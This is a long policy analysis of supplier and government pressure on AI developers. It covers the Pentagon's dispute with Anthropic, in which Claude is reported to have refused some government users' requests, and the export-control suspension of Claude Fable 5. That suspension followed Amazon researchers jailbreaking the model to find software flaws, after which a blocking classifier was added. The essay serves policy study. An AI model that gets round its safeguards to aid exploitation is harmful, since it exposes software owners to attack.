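The American military began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

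The Pentagon did not want a private company deciding which lawful military operations it could carry out. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. In a March statement, Anthropic added that it did not want to take part in operational decisions and objected only to two broad kinds of use.

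The talks collapsed in February 2026. The table gives the main events since then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| 4–5 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
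| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on four of five claims and strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

Hegseth initially went far beyond ending a contract. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, he announced the supply-chain risk designation on X before anyone at the Pentagon had contacted the company about it. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that he also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded he had no power to give. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the formal notice took effect immediately.

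Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than two days of the company's average revenue in the first half of 2026. The company stood to lose much more in sales to contractors. Some contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude, and had to rebuild software around other models. The government's purchasing agency, the GSA, also removed Anthropic from its lists of approved products. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the amount.

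### Why two courts disagreed

Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law at issue was meant to stop covert sabotage, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A day after the designation was final, Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's main analysis of the risk, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on contract terms, which Lin thought nobody would write to a suspected saboteur.

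The appeals court, considering a different law, reached a different conclusion. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail when needed. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, rather than for its opinions.

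Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out weaknesses in this reasoning. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals that the court cited, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could alter its military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory offer updates, which is true of every developer.

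The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. If her reading of the ruling is right, a developer that sells to the military has a reason to train fewer restrictions into its models, because the court counted such restrictions as evidence of risk.

By late November, the appeals court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot use the designation that Lin struck down.

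### What the Pentagon gained by switching

The Pentagon's pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, even though Anthropic lost the contract. The pressure had been more effective earlier, when Anthropic gave up its other restrictions during ordinary negotiations. Michael claimed in a November interview with CNBC that Anthropic's terms still forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This conflicts with Anthropic's account, but he may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers.

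OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day as the orders against Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow use for "all lawful purposes". They rule out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The two companies' stated limits cover similar subjects, but Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even if the government considered them legal, while OpenAI mostly accepted the government's legal limits.

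xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses a few days earlier. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used a lawsuit to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and describes all four relationships as close. The Pentagon therefore had several alternatives to Anthropic, as resource dependence theory would predict of a customer willing to make such a demand.

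Switching suppliers still took time. More than six months after the orders, the Pentagon was only "poised" to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than its public statements implied, at least for a few months.

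The Pentagon switched to military versions of other companies' models, on terms that give it more freedom. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses it considered dangerous, but it could not stop the military from pursuing those uses with another company's model. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had the same limit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so only selected organisations could use it. Claude Fable 5, released for general use, was the same model with much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the government made Anthropic withdraw both.

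The trouble over Anthropic's Fable began with Amazon, which owns a large stake in the company. Amazon's researchers had jailbroken the model and used it to identify software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the result to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but said he was worried about every frontier developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raises the question of why Amazon would hurt a company it had invested in. Amazon also runs a huge number of other companies' servers, so it may have feared attacks on those servers more than a loss on its shares.

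Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

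### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered foreigners from every country.

A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Export rules for foreigners inside the United States apply when someone releases the underlying technology to them, and the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

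The government could answer that a competitor can learn to copy a model by asking it millions of questions, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this is unpersuasive because people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet these rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

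The order also came about quickly. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem, and that he denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute.

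### Did Fable become safer?

The safeguards did change before Fable returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access began to return the next day.

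Anthropic also made promises that go beyond this one flaw:

- Government evaluators will get earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on security.
- It will work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is.

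On the proposed scale, a jailbreak is more serious if it offers more than existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to discover. By this standard, Amazon's discovery looks minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

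If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier added little protection and blocks more harmless programming requests than before, though Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the problem sound small. The promise of earlier government testing is probably worth more than the classifier, although it extends nearly two years of similar cooperation. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, without being ordered to.

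This is still the clearest case in which outside pressure led a frontier developer to adopt a specific safeguard. Amazon had the technical skill and the access to the model needed to identify the weakness. The government forced the change, and no one has reported that Amazon threatened to sell its shares or withhold computing power.

Several differences between the two demands help explain why the government got its way in June after failing in February. In February, the Pentagon mainly threatened to stop buying. In June, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone. The June demand, to block one jailbreak, was also narrow and easy to check, and Anthropic could meet it without giving up a principle.

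Anthropic's plan to list on the stock market may have strengthened the government's position in their standoff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic had recently begun the paperwork for the listing, and that investors would be wary of a company whose products the government might switch off at any time. Anthropic has not given the listing as a reason for settling, so its influence is an inference.

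The order also affected at least one competitor. On 26 June another developer launched its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that the developer described this as a short-term step towards a wider release.

### Do business customers reward safety?

Companies buy far more from developers than the Pentagon did. The New Republic reports that two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX. A fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.3 billion, 16 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's contract. Either customer could probably get Anthropic to take its requests seriously, but no published contract shows either one asking for stricter tests of dangerous abilities.

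Business customers get protection against risks that could cost them money. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic began promising to cover business customers' legal costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement over a model's output. Large buyers also routinely ask suppliers for independent security audits and limits on how long they keep data.

Catastrophic risks are different because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a flaw in Tarn's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a bank that uses the model would suffer $5 million of it. The expected damage to society is $10 million a year, but the bank's expected loss is only $5,000. Negotiating over the flaw would hardly be worth the bank's time.

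Customers sometimes resist safety measures. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the policy among the possible reasons for Anthropic's weaker third-quarter growth, along with disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. Users have also complained that Fable's safeguards block too many legitimate requests.

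Customers rarely switch AI suppliers for any reason. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11 per cent of companies had switched in the past year, and most of the rest had upgraded to their supplier's newer models or changed nothing. Respondents chose models mainly for their performance. A developer with the best model can therefore neglect safety for some time before it loses much business, and one with a safer but weaker model may gain little.

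Individual consumers reacted more strongly to the Pentagon dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on the weekend after the orders of 27 February, which suggests some people liked Anthropic's refusal. But many of those who downloaded it had probably only just heard of Claude, and a free download brings in no revenue by itself.

Government purchasing rules could create a more lasting demand for safety, because one rule applies to many contracts. So far the American government has mostly used them for other things. In March 2026 the GSA proposed contract terms that would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose, much as the Pentagon had demanded. A purchasing rule could also require a developer to publish its test results or admit outside evaluators, and a purchasing officer could check both before signing.

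## What happened when suppliers were used to change conduct in other industries?

Amazon's complaint about Fable is a rare case of a supplier helping to change an AI developer's safeguards. Other industries have a longer record, and researchers have measured the results in two cases. Card networks cut off Pornhub in 2020, and a 2010 US law led electronics companies to press metal smelters, in the hope of keeping money from armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

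### Card networks and Pornhub

In early December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof accused Pornhub of hosting videos of rape and of children. PhilSTAR Life's *Pornhub removes over 10 million videos from site* (2020) quotes his appeal to American Express, Mastercard and Visa to stop serving the site, as PayPal already had. Mastercard and Visa said they would investigate.

Pornhub banned downloads and limited new uploads to verified users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020), but Mastercard and Visa still stopped card payments on the site on 10 December. Bloomberg News' *Mastercard, Visa halt acceptance of their cards on Pornhub* (2020) reports that Mastercard ended payments after finding unlawful content, while Visa suspended them until it finished its own investigation. On 14 December, Pornhub took down the videos that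 unverified users had uploaded.

*Asymmetric content moderation in search markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used archived web pages to count the videos on Pornhub and its two largest rivals.

| Date | Pornhub | XNXX | XVideos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2020 | 13.77 million | 8.81 million | 9.75 million |
| 16 December 2020 | 2.90 million | 8.83 million | 9.74 million |
| 20 June 2021 | 3.28 million | 8.67 million | 9.75 million |

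Pornhub removed 10.9 million videos in a week, or 79 per cent of its library, and few had returned six months later. The payment cutoff is the most likely cause, because the removal came after it and went much further than the new upload rules. Those rules came before the cutoff, so bad publicity or the threat of losing payments must explain them.

The response was also crude, because Mastercard had objected to unlawful content but Pornhub sorted videos by who had uploaded them. Engadget reports that Pornhub removed 653,465 items during 2020 for breaking its rules. Even if all of those were among the 10.9 million, they would make up only 6 per cent, and nobody had checked the rest individually.

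Pornhub's moderators later became more selective. Components' *What content did Pornhub remove?* compares videos that moderators disabled after the purge with videos still online. The disabled videos had a median of 271,763 views, against 158,015 for those still online, which suggests that Pornhub had a commercial reason to keep the disabled videos up.

### Where the viewers went

Madio and colleagues also compared daily visits to adult sites in eight countries with visits to other kinds of website. Sites belonging to MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, lost 41 per cent of their traffic within a month. Over six months, visits to large rivals rose by 10 per cent and visits to "fringe" sites by 55 per cent. The fringe sites are small, mostly infringe copyright and are often malicious.

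These percentages overstate the fringe sites' importance because those sites started from a low base. They gained 6–7 million visits a day, while the large rivals gained 27–43 million and MindGeek lost 25–28 million. Most of the extra visits therefore went to big sites that had removed almost nothing.

The study measures visits and library sizes, so it is less clear what happened to the removed videos. The libraries of XNXX and XVideos hardly grew, which is evidence against mass re-uploading there. But those sites may already have had copies, and users who had downloaded videos from Pornhub could post them on fringe sites.

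Legal restrictions on viewers have had a similar problem. Since 2023, age-verification laws in 25 American states have led Pornhub and other prominent sites to block visitors from those states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* estimates that total time on adult sites fell by only about 10 per cent, partly because people disguised their location or used sites that ignored the laws.

The card networks changed Pornhub's conduct, but much of the demand for unverified material seems to have moved to sites they had not cut off. In 2021, Mastercard tried to address this by requiring every adult site that took its cards to verify the age and identity of anyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, and to review videos before publishing them. Fringe sites could ignore these rules because they make their money from advertising.

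*The Algorithmic Moderation of Sexual Expression* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that payment companies' demands on adult sites are out of proportion to the harmful content found there. If so, a supplier worried about its reputation may ask for more than the harm justifies.

### Why smelters became the point of control

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial reform law, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to report whether their products contain tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours. Armed groups in eastern Congo were taxing miners and traders of these "conflict minerals", and Congress hoped to reduce that income. The law set no penalty for buying minerals that funded these groups, so it relied on companies' fear of bad publicity.

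An electronics company can hardly inspect the roughly 3,000 mines in eastern Congo, many of which are small, remote and dangerous to visit. But the ore has to go through a smelter or refinery, and there are far fewer of those. Smelting also makes the metal's origin harder to trace, because it removes waste rock that can help identify the source and can mix metal from many mines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, therefore calls these plants "choke points" in *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

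Industry set up a programme to audit smelters and refiners. GAO counted 26 certified in 2013 and 85 by April 2014, when another 25 were working towards certification. GAO found that 28 of the 29 in the programme had passed for tantalum and 43 of 45 for gold, but only 13 of 27 for tin and one of nine for tungsten.

The pressure had begun well before these audits. In 2011 two industry groups, whose members included Apple, HP, Microsoft and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals did not fund conflict. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country. Many companies found it cheaper to leave Congo than to check whether its minerals funded conflict. They could easily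 buy elsewhere, because Congo produced about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum ore and a tiny share of its tin, tungsten and gold.

### What the boycott did in eastern Congo

Miners lost their incomes almost at once. Laura Seay, writing for the Center for Global Development in 2012, put the number out of work at between tens of thousands and 2 million, a wide range that reflects poor data. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) estimate in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* that the boycott raised the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines by at least 143 per cent. They found suggestive evidence that mothers had cut back on their babies' health care. The Congolese government had also banned small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so American companies were not solely responsible for the early losses.

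Several teams have studied the law's effect on violence by comparing areas it was likely to affect with other parts of eastern Congo. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) was the first such study, and Stoop and colleagues added three years of data and many more mines. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reported the most favourable result. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study.

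| Study | Period | Areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines | Areas with gold mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Battles shift away, but armed groups loot more | More battles |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | Armed groups and miners leave for gold areas | Battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Less conflict | More conflict |
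| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | No measurable effect | Violent events 69% more likely |

The percentages are for areas with an average number of gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues doubt the improvement that Baik and colleagues found, because Baik's team measured change from 2014, when companies first had to file reports. Buyers had begun to leave in 2010 and 2011, so the boycott was already under way for most of the "before" period. That seems like a serious flaw, though the two teams agree about gold.

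GAO also found no fall in violence, and it found that violence spread around gold mines. These findings shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because GAO used the same period, the same main data and apparently the same model as Rockmore and colleagues. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which wrote the reporting rule, disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Eastern Congo's wars also have many other causes, including Rwanda's support for the rebel group M23. But Rockmore and colleagues still find the gold result when they end their analysis in 2016, before the fighting escalated.

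Gold was an easy alternative for armed groups. It is valuable enough to smuggle in small amounts and hard to trace once melted. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule doesn't cover. Tin and tantalum are bulkier, but Chinese buyers still bought them at a large discount.

Conditions may have improved somewhat at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 35 per cent of these mines, compared with 55 per cent of gold mines. The difference is hard to attribute to the smelter audits without comparable figures from before 2010.

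In 2023, 62 per cent of the companies that investigated where their metal came from could not determine its source. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) put the figure for 2015 at 67 per cent, so given the margins of error there may have been no improvement. Smugglers also used the official tags to pass off minerals from unapproved mines as approved. In 2017 the commission's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left their investigations out of their reports, which gave companies less reason to investigate.

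The law changed what electronics companies and some smelters bought, but many companies changed little except their paperwork. It probably moved armed groups towards gold rather than weakening them.

### What separated success from failure

A demand works better when it specifies an action and is made to someone who can take it. Pornhub could remove videos overnight. Smelters could document where their ore came from, but Congress wanted less violence, which depended on armed groups that did not have to pass an audit.

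The supplier also has to be able to check the result. Mastercard could look at Pornhub and find unlawful videos, just as Kristof had. But a smelter that receives a tagged sack of ore has to trust that somebody attached the tag at the right mine.

Checking costs money and can drive customers away, so the supplier needs its own reason to insist on it. The card networks acted in 2020 because they feared bad publicity, and they later faced legal risk too. In July 2022 an American judge refused to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit by a woman who said Pornhub had hosted videos of her as a child. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments for advertising on the site. Smelters that sold to Apple had a similar reason to pass their audits, but a gold trader in Dubai with no such customers had none.

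Finally, supplier pressure works only when there is no easy alternative. In resource dependence theory, the test is whether the target can find another supplier, and Pornhub could not replace both card networks. But its viewers could find another site, and Congo's armed groups could find another mineral. A supplier with complete control over one company may therefore do little to reduce the harm unless it makes the same demand of that company's competitors.

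### How far the comparison holds for AI

Cloud providers resemble card networks in that a few of them serve many customers and can cut off a customer quickly. They could also require developers to do some things that are easy to check, such as encrypting model weights or publishing a test report.

The comparison fails for the quality of a safety test. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has a model that can give working instructions for a dangerous attack, but succeeds in only 2 per cent of attempts. The chance that a test finds this ability at least once depends on the number of attempts:

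10 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

200 attempts: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

Tarn could run the short test, probably find nothing and truthfully tell its cloud provider that the model had passed. The certificate would be like a genuine tag on a sack from the wrong mine. The provider could require 200 attempts, but Tarn could then ask easier questions or use less skilled testers. Only someone who understood the test and had access to the model could tell that the test had been weakened.

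A released model's safeguards are easier to inspect because a supplier can try to get around them itself, which is how Amazon found Fable's weakness. Dangerous answers are the AI equivalent of unlawful videos. A supplier can look for them without knowing how the developer tested the model, although by then the model is already in use.

Cloud providers also have weaker motives than the card networks had. Visa and Mastercard could easily do without Pornhub's fees, whereas Amazon has a huge contract with Anthropic and a stake in it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would have to be very damaging to outweigh that.

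Suppliers may also do as the electronics companies did and cut off a whole group to avoid checking each member, much as chip sellers pressed neoclouds to drop their Chinese customers. Careful developers could then lose their computing power along with careless ones, just as miners lost their incomes whether or not an armed group controlled their mine.

Displacement might be a smaller problem for the most capable models. Almost anyone can host a copied video, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so users who leave a restricted developer have few alternatives. If the conditions covered all of those companies, users could switch mainly to weaker models. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so they would be good enough for many purposes, and many are free to download.

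## Would removing a dependency change safety or only capability?

Nobody can observe how developers would have tested their AI models over the past four years if they had had fewer chips. Economists and AI researchers have instead built simple models of a race in which a developer can move faster by taking less care. In these models, losing an input can make a developer more careful, less careful or neither, depending largely on what its competitors lose. Evidence from real developers is thin, but it includes the computing power they give to safety research, independent safety ratings and several decisions to pause training in 2026.

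### How a lead makes room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

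A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures rivalry. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has a single rival, that each knows the other's capability, and that Tarn leads by Δ. Once Tarn has chosen its safety s, the rival can let Tarn win or cut its own precautions until it overtakes. To overtake, it must go just below a safety level of s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. Its expected payoffs are

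let Tarn win: s × (1 − e)

overtake Tarn: s − Δ

Overtaking gains the rival nothing as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. Tarn wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ ÷ e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e

With a rivalry of 0.5, increasing Tarn's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If Tarn led by 0.5 or more, it could choose complete safety.

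### Whose supply shrinks

This model doesn't include chips, but a developer with fewer chips would have lower capability. The table shows how safety changes when different developers lose chips, with rivalry still at 0.5.

| Who loses chips | Tarn's capability | Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The rival | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
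| Tarn, slightly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tarn, severely | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 (rival ahead) | 0.8 |
| Both, by half | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both, by the same amount | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The worst results come from cuts that bring the two developers closer together. A small cut to Tarn's supply halves the leader's safety, but a cut large enough to stop Tarn from competing doubles it. Halving both developers' capability also reduces safety, because the gap between them shrinks while they can still gain as much by skipping precautions. If the shortage also halved that gain, safety would stay at 0.4.

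American chip controls resemble the case in which the rival loses chips only if the developer is American and its closest rival is Chinese. The leading American developers' closest rivals are other American developers, so the comparison does not fit them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who lagged chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from a company with lawyers, staff and a reputation, but the result is consistent with the worry that Tarn would shorten its tests if it alone lost half its chips.

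The risk also depends on the number of developers. If every team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and all capabilities are public, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 per cent with five. An input so scarce that only two companies could afford it might therefore be safer than a plentiful one, though it would also concentrate power.

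Information can make the race more dangerous. In the same example, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would take full precautions, because neither can tell that it needs to cut corners. This is a reason to keep a cloud provider's records of training runs confidential. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises another model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

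### Dearer chips, and cheaper chips for the careful

A shortage can also work through prices. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and then ask what a higher price does. Safety in their model has the form

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

where safety is the odds against a disaster, A is a constant, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Performance rises with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power β. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ).

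If α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of safety starts at 80 per cent, a developer that halves both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 83 per cent when θ is 1.5, but lowers it to about 77 per cent when θ is 0.5. The chance rises in the first case because the cut reduces danger more than it reduces protection. More expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and this threshold is the same when developers can also change how they divide their spending.

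Nobody has a reliable measurement of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention early evidence that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly with size, but refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. They also tested their claims numerically, using many sets of parameter values, rather than proving them, and their economic model assumes that no developer joins or leaves the race.

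Their results show that giving a careful developer cheaper chips can reduce safety. A modest discount often does so if the developer is only somewhat more careful than its competitors, because the competitors cut corners to stay in the race and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it. A large enough discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety.

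It is sometimes better to help the less careful developer, because that developer responds more strongly to competitive pressure and has more room to improve when the pressure eases. If a cloud provider rewarded Anthropic for good testing with slightly cheaper machines, and OpenAI or xAI responded by testing less, the industry could become less safe overall.

### Slowing everyone down

If uneven cuts are risky, a government might try to slow all developers together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months when they race, and 69 months under a common limit on how much of their computing power they may use for capability research.

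Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when all three developers race, and the common rule reduces it to 4.1 per cent. If only one developer slows, its rivals slow only partly and most of the benefit disappears. Adding more developers makes each race harder. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers illustrate how the forces work and aren't predictions.

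A chip shortage would be a clumsy way to impose such a rule. Halving every developer's computing power throughout the period would lengthen the 18 months to only about 22, because in the model the supply still doubles every six months and research speed rises less than proportionally with chips. The effect on safety research would depend on how heavily it relies on chips. The table applies three assumptions about this to Gan's model, with every developer reserving 5 per cent of its computing power for safety.

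| What safety research depends on | Safety knowledge by the end, compared with full supply |
|---|---|
| Time and safety's share of computing power, whatever the total | 23% more |
| Half on time alone, half on the amount of computing power | 11% more |
| Entirely on the amount of computing power | No change |

Gan uses the assumption in the top row. The other rows keep Gan's rule that quadrupling the computing power behind safety research doubles what it produces, but apply it to the number of chips, which keeps growing. The middle row assumes that time and computing power would contribute equally at full supply. A shortage delays the models that safety researchers worry about, which helps if they mostly need time to think. If they mostly need to run large experiments, they end up no better off, because the extra months only make up for the missing chips. A fuller comparison would also count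 the longer time people would spend using each risky model.

### How much computing power goes to safety work

OpenAI's experience suggests that some safety researchers want many chips. In 2023 the company promised its safety team at the time 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never used close to 20 per cent.

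The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one source complained that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years or 5 per cent a year. Suppose Tarn made the same promise when it had 100,000 accelerators, and its fleet then grew to 300,000. At 20 per cent of the original fleet, the safety team would get 20,000 accelerators, or 6.7 per cent of the larger fleet. At 5 per cent, it would get 5,000, or 1.7 per cent.

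daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI could conceivably have met the narrower reading with a share that small, if its fleet had grown fast enough, though Fortune's sources plainly thought it had broken its word. A supplier or regulator that wanted to reserve computing power for safety would have to specify what the percentage applies to, over what period, and what work counts.

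Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes among the measures it wants the public to see. Safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Press reports disagree about what a further figure of 12 per cent measures. Mint reads it as safety's share of AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reads it as AI-driven research's share of the total.

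The 6 per cent figure covers only one week, so it can't show a trend, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety work. The figure also leaves out the machines that serve customers, so safety's share of everything Anthropic runs must be lower. Without comparable figures from competitors, it is hard to tell whether 6 per cent is high.

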